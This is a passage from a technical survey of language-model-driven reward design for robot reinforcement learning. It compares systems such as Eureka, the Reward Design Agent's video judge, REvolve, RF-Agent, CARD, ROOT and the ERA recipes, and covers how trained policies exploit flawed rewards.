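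Changing the measure may exclude only one of these two behaviours. The study compares search methods using a different benchmark score on these tasks, based on average forward speed. A humanoid that rocks in place should get almost nothing under that score, but one that hops backwards at 1 metre per second would still get full marks for walking. The supervised searches ranked their HumanoidBench candidates by the reference reward, not by this score.

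The study used Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks in which a robot arm assists a patient. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

That reward includes contact-force terms, but the policy may have scored high because the reward adds up over 1,000 steps, so a penalty on a few of them can be lost in the total. A metric that recorded the largest force in each attempt would have exposed the problem, as would Assistax's separate human preference reward, which gave this policy a poor score.

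Lee and colleagues call the general problem instruction misalignment, and blame coarse signals such as success rates, which let a policy complete the nominal task without following the instruction. In the scratching case, the reward measured force at every step and still missed the dangerous press, which suggests that finer measurements help only if they record the right feature of the behaviour.

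### When the reward and the metric share a mistake

In the cases so far, the metric left something out. A metric can also contain the same error as the reward, and then the two agree.

Suppose the description of the cheetah does not state which direction of pitch is positive. The model that writes the reward and the model that writes the metric both assume that positive means backwards, but in this simulator it means forwards. The reward therefore trains a front flip, which the metric counts as a backflip. Every random seed gives the same result, and the policy passes. If the error had been in the reward alone, the metric would have given a low score and the loop would have tried again.

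An independent measure can expose such a misreading. Wang and colleagues' grid worlds had their own test of whether the agent had reached the goal, so a reward based on misread action numbers could not make a failed attempt count as a success. If the same model had also written the metric from the same misreading, the metric might have hidden the problem.

Separate calls to a language model protect only partly against errors. In LEARN-Opt, the reward writer and all three analysers rely on the same map of column names, which comes from a single call. If that map swapped the ant's forward and sideways velocities, the rewards would train the ant to run sideways, and all three analysers could vote for the fastest sideways runner. Voting helps when one analyser picks a bad metric, but it cannot correct an error in a source they all share.

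Prompt-to-Policy writes the reward and the metric separately, but both are based on the same version of the user's request. By default, Google's Gemini is both the language model and the visual judge, so if it misinterprets an ambiguous phrase in one role, it may well do so in the others. The system accepts models from other companies, and using different models for different roles might reduce this risk, but the README reports no test of that.

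The task description itself may also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that some of its task descriptions were inaccurate. In that study, the model that wrote the rewards, the visual judge and the human raters all worked from the same description, so an error in it could mislead all three, and their agreement would not reveal it.

None of these studies measures how often a reward and its metric share an error. LEARN-Opt's test on 150 sets of candidates comes closest, because it compares the analysers' choices with those made using a human-written measure. However, it does not show whether a disagreement came from a misread description or a poor choice of metric.

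A check is more likely to catch an error shared by the reward and the metric if it uses information that neither of them used. Video of the cheetah shows which way it turned, regardless of the simulator's sign convention for pitch, so a visual judge could detect the front flip even if the same model had written both the reward and the metric.

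## How does a vision-language model judge a policy from video?

A visual judge may also detect faults that nobody thought to include in a coded metric. At Meta, Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent around such a judge and published its prompts and several worked examples.

### From an instruction to a score

The system starts from a written instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene. GPT-5, which does all the language and vision work during the search, splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. For a humanoid delivering a package, it produced seven, from standing upright to stopping when the package is within 0.1 metres of its destination.

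GPT-5 then writes several candidate rewards. Each is a weighted sum of components based on the subtasks, plus a large bonus when the policy passes the environment's own success test. The system trains one policy per candidate with soft actor-critic, another standard learning algorithm. To save computation, training may start from the best policy of the previous round.

The system records three rollouts of each policy. GPT-5 judges each rollout from 20 frames, the logged values of the reward components, the reward code, the instruction and the list of subtasks. It describes what the robot does in each subtask, then gives a score with a reason. The score must be 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure. GPT-5 is also prompted to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling, and to treat every subtask after a failed one as failed unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

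Suppose there are $K$ rollouts and $J$ subtasks, and $s_{n,k,j}$ is the score of candidate $n$ on subtask $j$ in rollout $k$. The candidate's search score is the plain average, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest one:

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}, \qquad n^{\star} = \arg\max_{n}\, \bar{s}_n$$

Every subtask has equal weight, so delivering the package counts for only a seventh of the total. This makes it hard for a policy to win by throwing the package, but it can also favour a policy that never finishes the task. A humanoid that did the first six subtasks perfectly but left the package short of its destination would average 0.86, while one that delivered the package but only half satisfied the other six would average 0.57.

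After scoring, GPT-5 summarizes the recurring failures described in the reasons from the three rollouts. It may reword one subtask to rule out an unintended strategy, but the number of subtasks stays the same. It then writes the next batch of rewards using the best reward so far, the summary and the updated subtask list. It is instructed to make one change that addresses the main failures.

### The humanoid that pushed with its torso

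In the package task, the instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. One early policy crouched behind the box and leaned on it with its upper body. The judge scored one of its rollouts as follows:

| Subtask | Score | What the judge reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 | Upright at first, then crouched |
| Walk to the box and get behind it | 1 | Reached the correct side |
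| Place both hands on the rear face | 0.5 | Leaned on the box, with weak and uneven hand contact |
| Align body and box with the destination | 1 | Box moved straight towards the target |
| Push while keeping balance | 0.5 | Steady push, but from a low crouch |
| Adjust the force for a smooth approach | 0.5 | Slowed down near the target |
| Stop within 0.1 m of the destination | 0.5 | Stopped very close, but the success test never passed |

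The average is 0.64. GPT-5 concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for hand contact. It reworded the third subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push, and then changed the code to match. If $v$ is the speed of the box towards its destination and $c_L$ and $c_R$ are contact scores between 0 and 1 for the left and right hands, the new forward-motion component is

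$$r_{\text{forward}} = \left(1 - e^{-\max(v,\,0)}\right)\cdot \min(c_L,\, c_R)$$

At half a metre per second, the first factor is 0.39, so a torso push would earn 0.39 without the second factor. With it, the robot earns almost nothing if either hand is far from the box. The second factor takes the minimum over the two hands, since an average would still give half the reward to a robot that used one hand. The revision also multiplies the reward for progress towards the destination by this factor, whereas the initial reward printed with the example rewarded progress however the robot pushed.

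Lee and colleagues tracked the package task over all five rounds using the benchmark's success rate and an alignment score, which is a separate model's rating of how well the video matches the instruction. Success reached 100% within the first two rounds, when alignment was only 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68 by the fourth or fifth round (the text and the figure caption differ), compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Ranking candidates by success alone would not have favored the later policies.

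The repaired reward still has a gap because its contact score measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, not whether the hand touches the box. The score falls off roughly as $e^{-5d}$ for a distance of $d$ metres, so two palms pressed flat against the box 40 cm apart score only about 0.37 each, while a hand near the centre but 2 cm short of the surface scores about 0.9. A humanoid could therefore hold its hands near that point and keep pushing with its torso. The published example doesn't show a policy doing this, but if one did, the judge would have to detect it from the frames, because the logged contact score would be high.

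### A charger held in front of its socket

In a second published example, a robot arm has to pick up a charger and plug it in. One policy grasped the charger, lifted it and lined it up, then held it just in front of the socket until time ran out. The benchmark's test would count this as a failure. The judge gave full marks for the first three subtasks, 0.5 for alignment and 0 for insertion, for an average of 0.7.

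It suggested that the reward levelled off near the socket, so the arm gained too little by pushing further. The initial reward printed with the example supports this. Its main position component is $2e^{-d/0.05}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the fully inserted position. Moving from 1 cm away to 5 mm, which counts as success, raises that component only from 1.64 to 1.81. The revised reward adds a component that decays over 1 cm instead of 5 cm. If the arm is holding the charger in perfect alignment, the same movement raises the new component from 0.74 to 1.21.

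However, GPT-5's notes for this edit describe a different fault, a position reward that was too weak when the charger was *far* from the socket. As with Eureka's edits, the code may improve the policy even if the explanation is wrong. The hovering might have been visible in the numbers alone, since the grasp component stayed at its maximum while the success bonus stayed at zero. The torso push is a stronger case for using images, because no reward component measured what the torso was touching.

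### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested the Reward Design Agent on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill, all set on a tabletop, and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Each search had five rounds, with four candidates per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. They used three random seeds for each task. Their version of Eureka had the same language model, instructions and training budget, but revised its rewards using numerical statistics. A full search with the Reward Design Agent took about 20 to 40 GPU hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task.

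To measure alignment, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each final policy four times each, from 1 for completely incorrect to 5 for fully correct. The alignment score for each task was the average of its 60 ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

On ManiSkill, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, while Eureka scored 0.87 on both. The benchmark's human-written rewards scored 0.68 and 0.74. Both automated methods had perfect alignment on six of the 12 tasks. Most of the difference in alignment between them came from plugging in a charger (1.00 against Eureka's 0.33) and lifting a peg upright (1.00 against 0.46). Eureka's policies for lifting the peg passed the benchmark's test every time, so only the ratings distinguished the two methods on that task. On the harder task of inserting a peg from the side, Eureka did better on both alignment (0.88 against 0.50) and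 success (0.99 against 0.67).

The differences were larger on HumanoidBench:

| Task | Alignment, Reward Design Agent | Alignment, Eureka | Success, Reward Design Agent | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
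| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that numerical statistics may be enough for short tasks but that visual feedback becomes essential for long ones. The package result fits this conclusion well, but the door result doesn't, since neither method solved the task and Eureka had the higher alignment. With four long tasks and three seeds each, one unusual task can change the average a lot.

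### What the ablation separates

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Lee and colleagues started from Eureka and added the parts one at a time. They used two tasks, the charger and the package, and averaged the results:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts training from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses individual rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
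| Also uses subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Trajectory analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment, but it adds images, step-by-step reward logs from individual rollouts, and an instruction to look for unnatural behaviour all at once. The Eureka prompts, by contrast, ask the model to improve the chance of success. No version of the system received the same logs and questions without the images, so the experiment shows that examining individual rollouts helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the images.

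The benefit of subtasks is less certain. Lee and colleagues credit them with raising the success rate from 0.83 to 1.00, mainly on the charger task. However, their per-task success rates for the full system are 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package. These average about 0.83, which would mean that subtasks did not improve the success rate.

The number of candidates also made a large difference, and detailed criticism of a single reward did not make up for trying only one. On these two tasks, the full system reached an alignment of 0.46 and a success rate of 0.20 with one reward per round, and an alignment of 0.84 and a success rate of 1.00 with eight.

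### The final rating also comes from a model

The alignment results depend on GPT-4.1's ratings, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check them against. They used GPT-4.1 for the final rating and GPT-5 during the search to reduce the risk that a judge would favour its own choices. GPT-4.1 also received 50 frames instead of 20, and no reward logs.

This helps, but the two models come from the same company and may make the same errors, which averaging 60 ratings would not remove. If both mistook a certain kind of shove for a gentle push, the search would select policies that shoved, and those policies would also score well in the final rating. Eureka's search did not use a visual judge, so its policies would not have benefited from the same mistake.

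The benchmark's success rate is a partial check, because it comes from a program that neither model can influence. In the package task, the Reward Design Agent's policies got the box to the target in every test, so better alignment did not make delivery less reliable. But the success rate does not measure how the box got there. Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time, and the claim that they pushed less well is based on GPT-4.1's ratings and the videos.

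The two measures conflict on the basketball task. GPT-4.1 gave the Reward Design Agent's policies perfect alignment, but the benchmark recorded no successes. Under the rating instructions, a video earns the top mark only if the robot performs every action and achieves every goal. Either GPT-4.1 mistook failed shots for baskets, or the benchmark's test required something that the task instruction did not make clear. Lee and colleagues say the robot failed because the reward for catching the ball discouraged it from learning to throw, which makes the perfect rating harder to accept. Without this task, the average alignment on HumanoidBench would be 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, so the agent would still lead, but by less.

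The success rate is also not fully independent of the search, because the prompts include the environment's success condition and the candidate rewards add a bonus when it is met. That bonus appears in the logs, and in the package example the judge cited its absence as evidence that the robot had not finished. The judge can often infer the benchmark score from the bonus, even though the loop counts as unsupervised. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise success from video. Someone with a new task would have to write a success test first or run the system without one, and the experiments do not show how well the system would work without it.

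### The judge reads logs from the reward it is judging

The judge is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images and then "classify success using reward values". Those values come from the candidate reward, which the judge is supposed to evaluate.

Suppose two candidates produce the same behaviour in the package task, with both hands 30 cm from the centre of the box's rear face. One reward computes contact as $e^{-5d}$ and logs a value of 0.22. The other computes it as $e^{-d}$ and logs 0.74. A judge that relied on these logs might mark the first as a failure and the second as a partial success. The loop would then keep the second reward because its formula gives higher values for the same distance. Comparing reward totals across candidates has the same problem, which a visual judge was supposed to avoid.

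The published package example shows that this risk is real, but not that it changed any result. The judge gave hand contact half marks partly because the logged value never came close to 1. A looser formula could have brought the value close to 1 even if the push were identical. Lee and colleagues give the judge the reward code, so it could in principle allow for the scale, but they do not test whether it does.

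Measurements can help the judge because a hand that touches a box and a hand that stops just short of it can look the same in a still frame. The simulator, rather than the candidate reward, could supply the same measurements for every candidate, such as the distance from each hand to the box or the force between them. A faulty reward then could not alter the measurements used to judge its own policy.

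### Descriptions, verdicts and advice

A score for each policy lets the loop rank candidates, while a written reason helps the model revise them. The Reward Design Agent gets both from its judge. Three other systems divide this work differently:

| System | What the vision-language model sees | What it returns | What decides whether to keep a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | Rollout frames, reward code and reward logs | A score and a reason for each subtask | The average score |
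| VIRAL | Video of the policy | A description of its behaviour | Success rate |
| CRAFT | Rollout snapshots and simulator measurements, then plots of reward components | A pass or fail with reasons, then advice | The pass or fail verdict |
| AgenticRL | A picture of the scene | A reward function, and advice based on coded metrics | Success rate in simulation |

VIRAL (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic et al., 2025) uses a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe what a policy does in a video. A second model combines this description with training statistics to work out what went wrong, and a third rewrites the reward. A person can also supply the description. ROOT uses video descriptions in a similar way.

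They tested the video feedback on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two poles. Over ten runs, one round of feedback improved the success rate by an average of 18.33%. The paper does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. It also does not report a version that revised the reward without the description, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

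Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues also had 25 people rate videos for how well the policies followed instructions, so VIRAL has human ratings that the Reward Design Agent lacks. But that study compared instructions given as text, annotated images or both, and did not test whether video descriptions improved the behaviour.

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of robots on a sequence of up to five subtasks. After each training run, a vision-language model uses snapshots and simulator measurements to decide whether the team has passed the subtask. If so, training moves on to the next one. If not, the model is called again to give advice based on plots of the reward components, and a language model uses that advice to rewrite the reward. After three failed revisions, the system picks the best policy so far and moves on.

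In one example, two robot arms had to raise a pot by 5 cm and failed. The feedback was that the lifting reward was too weak compared with the reward for keeping the pot level. The old reward function multiplied the square of the height in metres by 80, which gives 0.2 at 5 cm. The new one multiplied the height by 200, which gives 10, and halved the weight on keeping the pot level. The next policy lifted the pot high enough.

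The judge's published explanation of another failed lift is almost entirely numerical. For example, the pot rose only 1.6 cm, and one gripper held its handle in 34 of 790 steps. A coded metric could have measured both. These measurements come from the simulator, so they do not change when the reward formula changes, unlike the Reward Design Agent's logs.

Choi and colleagues compared their revision process with a version that generated new rewards after a failure without advice. Across three tasks with five searches each, 11 of 15 searches with advice produced a policy that succeeded at least once, compared with four of 15 without it. The best policies scored closer together, at 90% with advice and 86% without it for two robots passing through a gate, 60% and 55% on a seesaw, and 100% and 88% for the pot. Because the comparison removed the advice step but kept the pass-or-fail judge, it gives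 little evidence about whether watching the rollout helped.

*AgenticRL* (Khan, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to drones. GPT-5.5 receives a picture of the scene, with its gates, obstacles and landing pads, before it writes a reward. A program then records the trained policy's collisions, landing accuracy and other measurements, and GPT-5.5 uses these rather than video to write instructions for revising the reward. The loop keeps the reward with the highest success rate in simulation.

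The full system succeeded in 93% to 100% of simulated trials, depending on the task. Without the picture, success fell from 96% to 65% for avoiding obstacles and landing, from 93% to 48% for crossing a barrier and landing, and only from 100% to 95% for flying through a gate. Without the step that turns measurements into advice, success was between 50% and 62% on all five tasks. Images helped the model understand the scene when it wrote the reward, while coded metrics provided the evidence about the drone's behaviour.

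## How does the loop choose what to keep, and do more rounds help?

Once every candidate has a score, the loop selects the rewards that the next batch will build on. Eureka keeps the highest-scoring reward in the batch and discards the rest, including any that solved part of the task well.

A loop that always builds on the latest round's best reward can also get worse between rounds. Suppose the best reward in round 2 leads to 80% success and the best in round 3 to only 60%. Round 4 then starts from the 60% reward. The loop may still return the 80% reward at the end, but its remaining rounds go to improving a worse one. The simplest fix is to keep building on the *incumbent*, the best reward so far, until a new candidate beats it. However, each new candidate is then a revision of the incumbent, so the search may get stuck on a reward structure that works fairly well but can't be improved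 much.

### Keeping a population

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) argues that Eureka's rule wastes useful rewards and converges too early. It divides its rewards among several groups, called islands. To create a new reward, it picks an island, favouring those with higher average scores, then samples parents from it, again favouring high scores. GPT-4 either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two.

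After training, the new reward joins the island if its score is at least the island's average. On an island with scores of 20, 40 and 60, a reward that scores 45 would join, and a later round could combine its good grasping component with another reward's lifting component. Rewards occasionally move between islands but otherwise develop separately, so one early success is less likely to dominate the whole population.

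Hazra and colleagues also object to Eureka's reliance on a task score, because anyone who could write a good score for a task such as driving could probably have written a good reward. In REvolve, people watch pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds and choose the one they prefer. The Elo system used for chess ratings turns these choices into scores. The viewers also mark what was satisfactory or needed work, and GPT-4 receives those comments when it revises the reward.

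### Searching a tree

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every trained reward in a tree, where each reward is a child of the one it revised. A node holds the reward code, the reasoning behind it, the task score and the training statistics. To choose where to expand the tree, the system starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s) = \frac{Q(s)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_p+1)}{N(s)}} + \sigma(v(s))\right)$$

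$Q(s)$ reflects the scores of the reward at node $s$ and its descendants, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. $N(s)$ counts visits to the node and $N_p$ counts visits to its parent, so the square root is larger for branches visited less often. The last term, $v(s)$, is a language model's rating of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy, and $\sigma$ rescales this rating. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search.

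Suppose, for example, that the search has visited a parent 12 times. One child has a rescaled value of 0.9 and eight visits, and another has 0.6 and two visits. If we leave out the language model's rating, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives them scores of 1.30 and 1.40, so the search picks the less-visited child. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives 0.98 and 0.76, so it picks the child with the higher rescaled value.

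The language model's rating is meant for hard tasks, where the early rewards may all score too close to zero to tell apart. The rating is a guess about the code that influences which branch receives training, but its influence shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases.

At the chosen node, the model receives one of five kinds of instruction: change the reward's structure, change only its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the sequence of edits that led to the node, or write a reward structurally different from others in the tree. Without such instructions, a model may spend round after round adjusting coefficients.

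### Screening rewards on stored rollouts

All these rules apply after training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) introduces CARD, which can reject a reward before training. CARD writes one reward per round and keeps rollouts from earlier rounds. It scores each stored rollout with the new reward, and skips training if the successful rollouts do not score higher than the failed ones.

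The example button reward from earlier, with its oversized reach component, would probably fail this test. It gives about 10.4 points a step for hovering beside the button and 11.4 for holding it down. Suppose the arm in one stored rollout hovers from step 50 to step 500, while the arm in another takes 250 steps to reach the button and then holds it down until step 500. If each gets about 6 points a step on the way, the failed rollout collects about 4,980 points and the successful one about 4,350. CARD would therefore reject the reward without training on it for a million steps.

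The screen needs at least one stored successful rollout, so it cannot help while every policy fails. A reward that passes the screen may still be hard to learn from, or may favour wrong behaviour that no stored rollout contains.

With a strong model, a simple screen may have little to reject. During its development work, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether each candidate gave more reward to an expert's rollouts than to a random policy's. This test is easier to pass than CARD's, and it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

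### ROOT's experiment tree

RF-Agent uses a formula based largely on scores to choose where to search next. ROOT, which Sadikoglu and colleagues built for behaviours that are hard to score, has language models choose instead. Its tree stores each reward with its trained policy, training statistics, a description of the rollout video, the reason for the edit and a short lesson from the result. It also stores experiments that crashed. A separate document collects lessons that apply across branches.

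Before each new experiment, a *proposer* examines the tree and suggests which reward to revisit and what to change. A *critic* must find at least one node that the proposer overlooked and at least one weakness in the proposal. After one or more exchanges, a *strategist* chooses the parent reward and writes instructions for editing it, including which components to keep and what result would refute the idea. Another call writes the code, and the system trains a new policy from scratch.

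Suppose an ant-like robot has to creep like a spider. One policy moves its legs in the right order but barely moves forward. The next reward adds an incentive for speed, and the robot starts to hop. A search that ranked policies by speed would rank the hopping robot higher. ROOT's prompt describes coordinated legs without forward movement as a valuable partial success, so the proposer can return to the earlier reward and try a different edit. If at least two edits to the same reward have brought no improvement, the proposer is instructed to edit a different reward or try a new structure.

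Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah had to move forward as fast as possible, a four-legged ant had to crawl sideways like a crab or creep like a spider, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog had to trot, pace or canter. Three video models not used in the search rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five baselines.

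That baseline was Language to Rewards, a 2023 system. Most of ROOT's lead over it came from Hopper and the canter, where CARD did as well or nearly as well as ROOT. The best baseline scores on each task average 4.03, so ROOT's main advantage was that it did fairly well on every task.

People also compared videos of ROOT with videos of the baselines on the canter and the two ant tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task.

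The experiment on memory had a much larger effect. On the same three tasks, Sadikoglu and colleagues removed access to earlier experiments and then also removed the video descriptions:

| Version | Alignment, out of 5 | Movement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| No access to earlier experiments | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| Also no video descriptions | 1.84 | 1.9% |

The accuracy figure comes from simulator states and measures whether the feet touched the ground in the right pattern. It fell along with the video ratings, so the raters' taste alone doesn't explain the drop. However, the reported spread covers repeated rollouts of one selected policy, not repeated searches, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The methods in the main comparison also used different numbers of candidates.

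### Credit for individual components

A reward that fails overall may contain one good component. REvolve can pass that component on through crossover, but it scores only whole rewards. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of named components and assembles each reward as a weighted sum of up to five of them. In each round, a language model proposes three variants of the pool by adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting components.

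After training, the system discards any variant whose performance falls too far below the best so far. It merges the components of the remaining variants. If two variants contain different versions of a component, it keeps the one from the better-performing variant. If it discards every variant, it returns to the previous pool and gives the model a record of what failed.

Each component's weight combines the language model's assessment of it with the correlation between its value and task performance during training, allowing for a short delay. When choosing components, the system gives a bonus to those it has seldom used.

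A reward component can matter even if it correlates weakly with performance. In Eureka's running humanoid, the height term stayed flat while speed rose, because the robot was already upright. Its correlation with performance would probably have been weak, yet removing it might have let the robot fall. A component can also rise with performance without having caused the improvement.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks, with about 80 candidate rewards for each method. MLREF's average was 25.2% above the better baseline on seven tasks grouped as locomotion and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. But Eureka had the highest mean on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. Large gains on a few tasks, such as opening a cabinet and stacking blocks, account for much of MLREF's lead in the averages.

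They also argue that returning to the previous pool makes the search more stable, and illustrate this with two tasks on which the baselines' scores swing widely between rounds. But Eureka's final reward scored higher than MLREF's on both tasks (17.1 against 11.8 for turning an object in a robot hand, and 0.72 against 0.64 for a catching task), so avoiding bad rounds did not guarantee a better final reward.

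Removing the pool cut average performance on three test tasks to 73% of the full system's, and removing the step where the model reflects on results cut it to 53%. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o lowered performance more than removing any single part of the search, to 41%.

### Six methods with the same training budget

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the language models, simulators and budgets differ. *A Bird's-Eye View* reimplemented Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, the Reward Design Agent and R\*, a variant of Eureka that transplants components between rewards and refits their numerical settings. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. The tests covered 21 tasks from four sets of environments, with five or ten searches per task. CARD ran on only two of the sets.

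An automated version of REvolve was the strongest method overall, losing only to the Reward Design Agent on HumanoidBench. This version used the benchmark's own measures instead of human preferences, and three islands instead of the original thirteen. Confidence intervals for the other methods overlapped, so the experiment showed no consistent order among them. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than one might expect from a tenfold difference in training.

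Additional rounds brought diminishing gains. *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later edits mainly tune the coefficients. To support this, it measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, on a scale where 0 means that both favour the same policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the Meta-World tasks, three of the four methods started at about 0.2 and stayed there. The distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

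The language model therefore got close to the reference reward on its first attempt and did not get closer by revising. This is only indirect evidence about coefficients, since two quite different rewards can be equally far from the reference. A reward's distance from the reference also barely correlated with the benchmark score, so a reward does not have to resemble the reference to train a good policy.

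Every round adds candidates, so the best score can rise even if the feedback is useless. To separate these effects, *A Bird's-Eye View* ran Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks, dividing the same number of candidates into rounds in different ways. With 16 candidates, the division made little difference on seven tasks. On three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so revision helped. With 80 candidates, one round without feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Feedback seems to help most when the task is hard and there are few candidates, although most of these tasks were too easy to show a difference.

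### Four design choices that helped

*A Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 design choices on Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD, and only four clearly improved the benchmark score.

A policy can get worse late in training, so the loop saves copies along the way and evaluates the one that earned the most under the candidate reward used to train it. The loop can choose this copy without a benchmark score because all the copies trained on the same reward, which makes their totals comparable.

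Another is to give the language model a summary of the evaluation, and a third is to include the last four turns of the search in its prompt. The fourth is to rank candidates by task success, which is possible only if someone has written a success test.

Keeping 16 survivors and dividing rewards between two islands did not clearly help, even though REvolve, which uses a population and islands, was the strongest published method. REvolve's advantage may come from a combination of features or from something the test did not isolate. Effects varied widely between tasks, so a feature with an unclear result may still be useful. With 30 comparisons, one of the four apparent successes could be due to chance.

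### The ERA recipes

*A Bird's-Eye View* then tried to build a better method by changing the Reward Design Agent step by step. It tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not mastered. Many changes had little effect or made results worse. For example, asking the language model to write from different personas lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points.

The last configuration, ERA-U, beat the Reward Design Agent by 0.21. It has five additions:

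- the model explains its design before writing the code, an idea from RF-Agent
- the loop evaluates each policy at its peak
- the visual judge gives a continuous score, taken twice
- the judge sees simulator states as well as images
- the loop keeps the incumbent unless a new candidate beats it

The final step added the peak rule, switched off early stopping and raised the number of trained policies to 40, all at once. The lead over the Reward Design Agent rose from 0.01 to 0.21, but some of the increase may have come from the extra training.

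ERA-S works the same way, except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by the success test on Meta-World, instead of the judge's score. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of the Reward Design Agent. But four older methods shared the highest scores on seven of the 20 tasks that distinguished the methods.

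The 24 configurations competed on only four tasks, so the winning configuration might have suited only those. *A Bird's-Eye View* repeated the ranking without those four tasks, and again without all seven tasks used during development. ERA-S and ERA-U still came first and second. ERA-U's searches never use the benchmark score, but the people who developed the recipe used it to compare configurations. Someone with an entirely new kind of task could reuse the recipe, but would need a trusted measure of performance to repeat its development.

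### Revising more than the reward

A policy may perform poorly because of a bad training setup, even when the reward is good. Prompt-to-Policy can revise the learning settings, and the Reward Design Agent can start training from an earlier policy. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, also has a language model choose how much to vary physical properties of the simulation so that the policy will work on a real robot. LIMEN, a system from 2026, revises both the reward and the observations the policy receives.

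In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) leave out reinforcement learning. In their method, PromptPO, a language model receives a fixed reward function and writes the policy directly as a Python program. Each round, it writes ten candidates, runs them, and receives the best one's total reward, along with measurements from a separate program it also wrote. It then comments on the result and writes ten more.

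PromptPO matched or beat the best standard learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, usually with far fewer simulated steps. On four Meta-World tasks, including the button press, it found its best policy after one or a few rounds of feedback. Its programs were mostly proportional controllers, which move the gripper faster the further it is from its target. These controllers work well when actions move the gripper directly.

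PromptPO did worse than reinforcement learning on four of six MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, where the program has to set the torque at every joint. The 15 successes also include two randomly generated grid worlds that neither approach solved, because the agent had to visit two special cells in the right order before reaching the goal. When the prompt explained this rule, PromptPO produced a policy that followed it. Some familiar tasks may have been easier because the language model had seen them in training. In an early test, the model reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with a new one.

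PromptPO replaces the training procedure, $A$, and leaves the reward, $R$, unchanged. If the reward favours hovering beside the button, a program that scores higher will hover more reliably.

### What improves with more rounds

In the controlled comparisons, more rounds help the search converge in the second sense, which is finding a policy with a higher benchmark score. The gains shrink, however, and some of them come from the extra attempts. These experiments do not show that the policy gets closer to what the designer intended. Human raters found that no method in *A Bird's-Eye View*, including the two ERA recipes, consistently combined success with natural behaviour on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

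Some evidence points to improvement in the third sense. In Lee and colleagues' package task, alignment kept rising after success reached 100%, but a model rated the alignment. ROOT's final policies won a modest majority of human comparisons, which does not show how much each round contributed. REvolve's original design addresses the question most directly because human preferences decide which rewards it keeps, but the version that did best in the controlled comparison had no human viewers.

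## When does a visual judge score a policy wrongly?

A visual judge can score a policy wrongly for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model may help when the judge misreads the frames, but not when the camera does not show an object the judge needs to see.

### The camera hides the outcome

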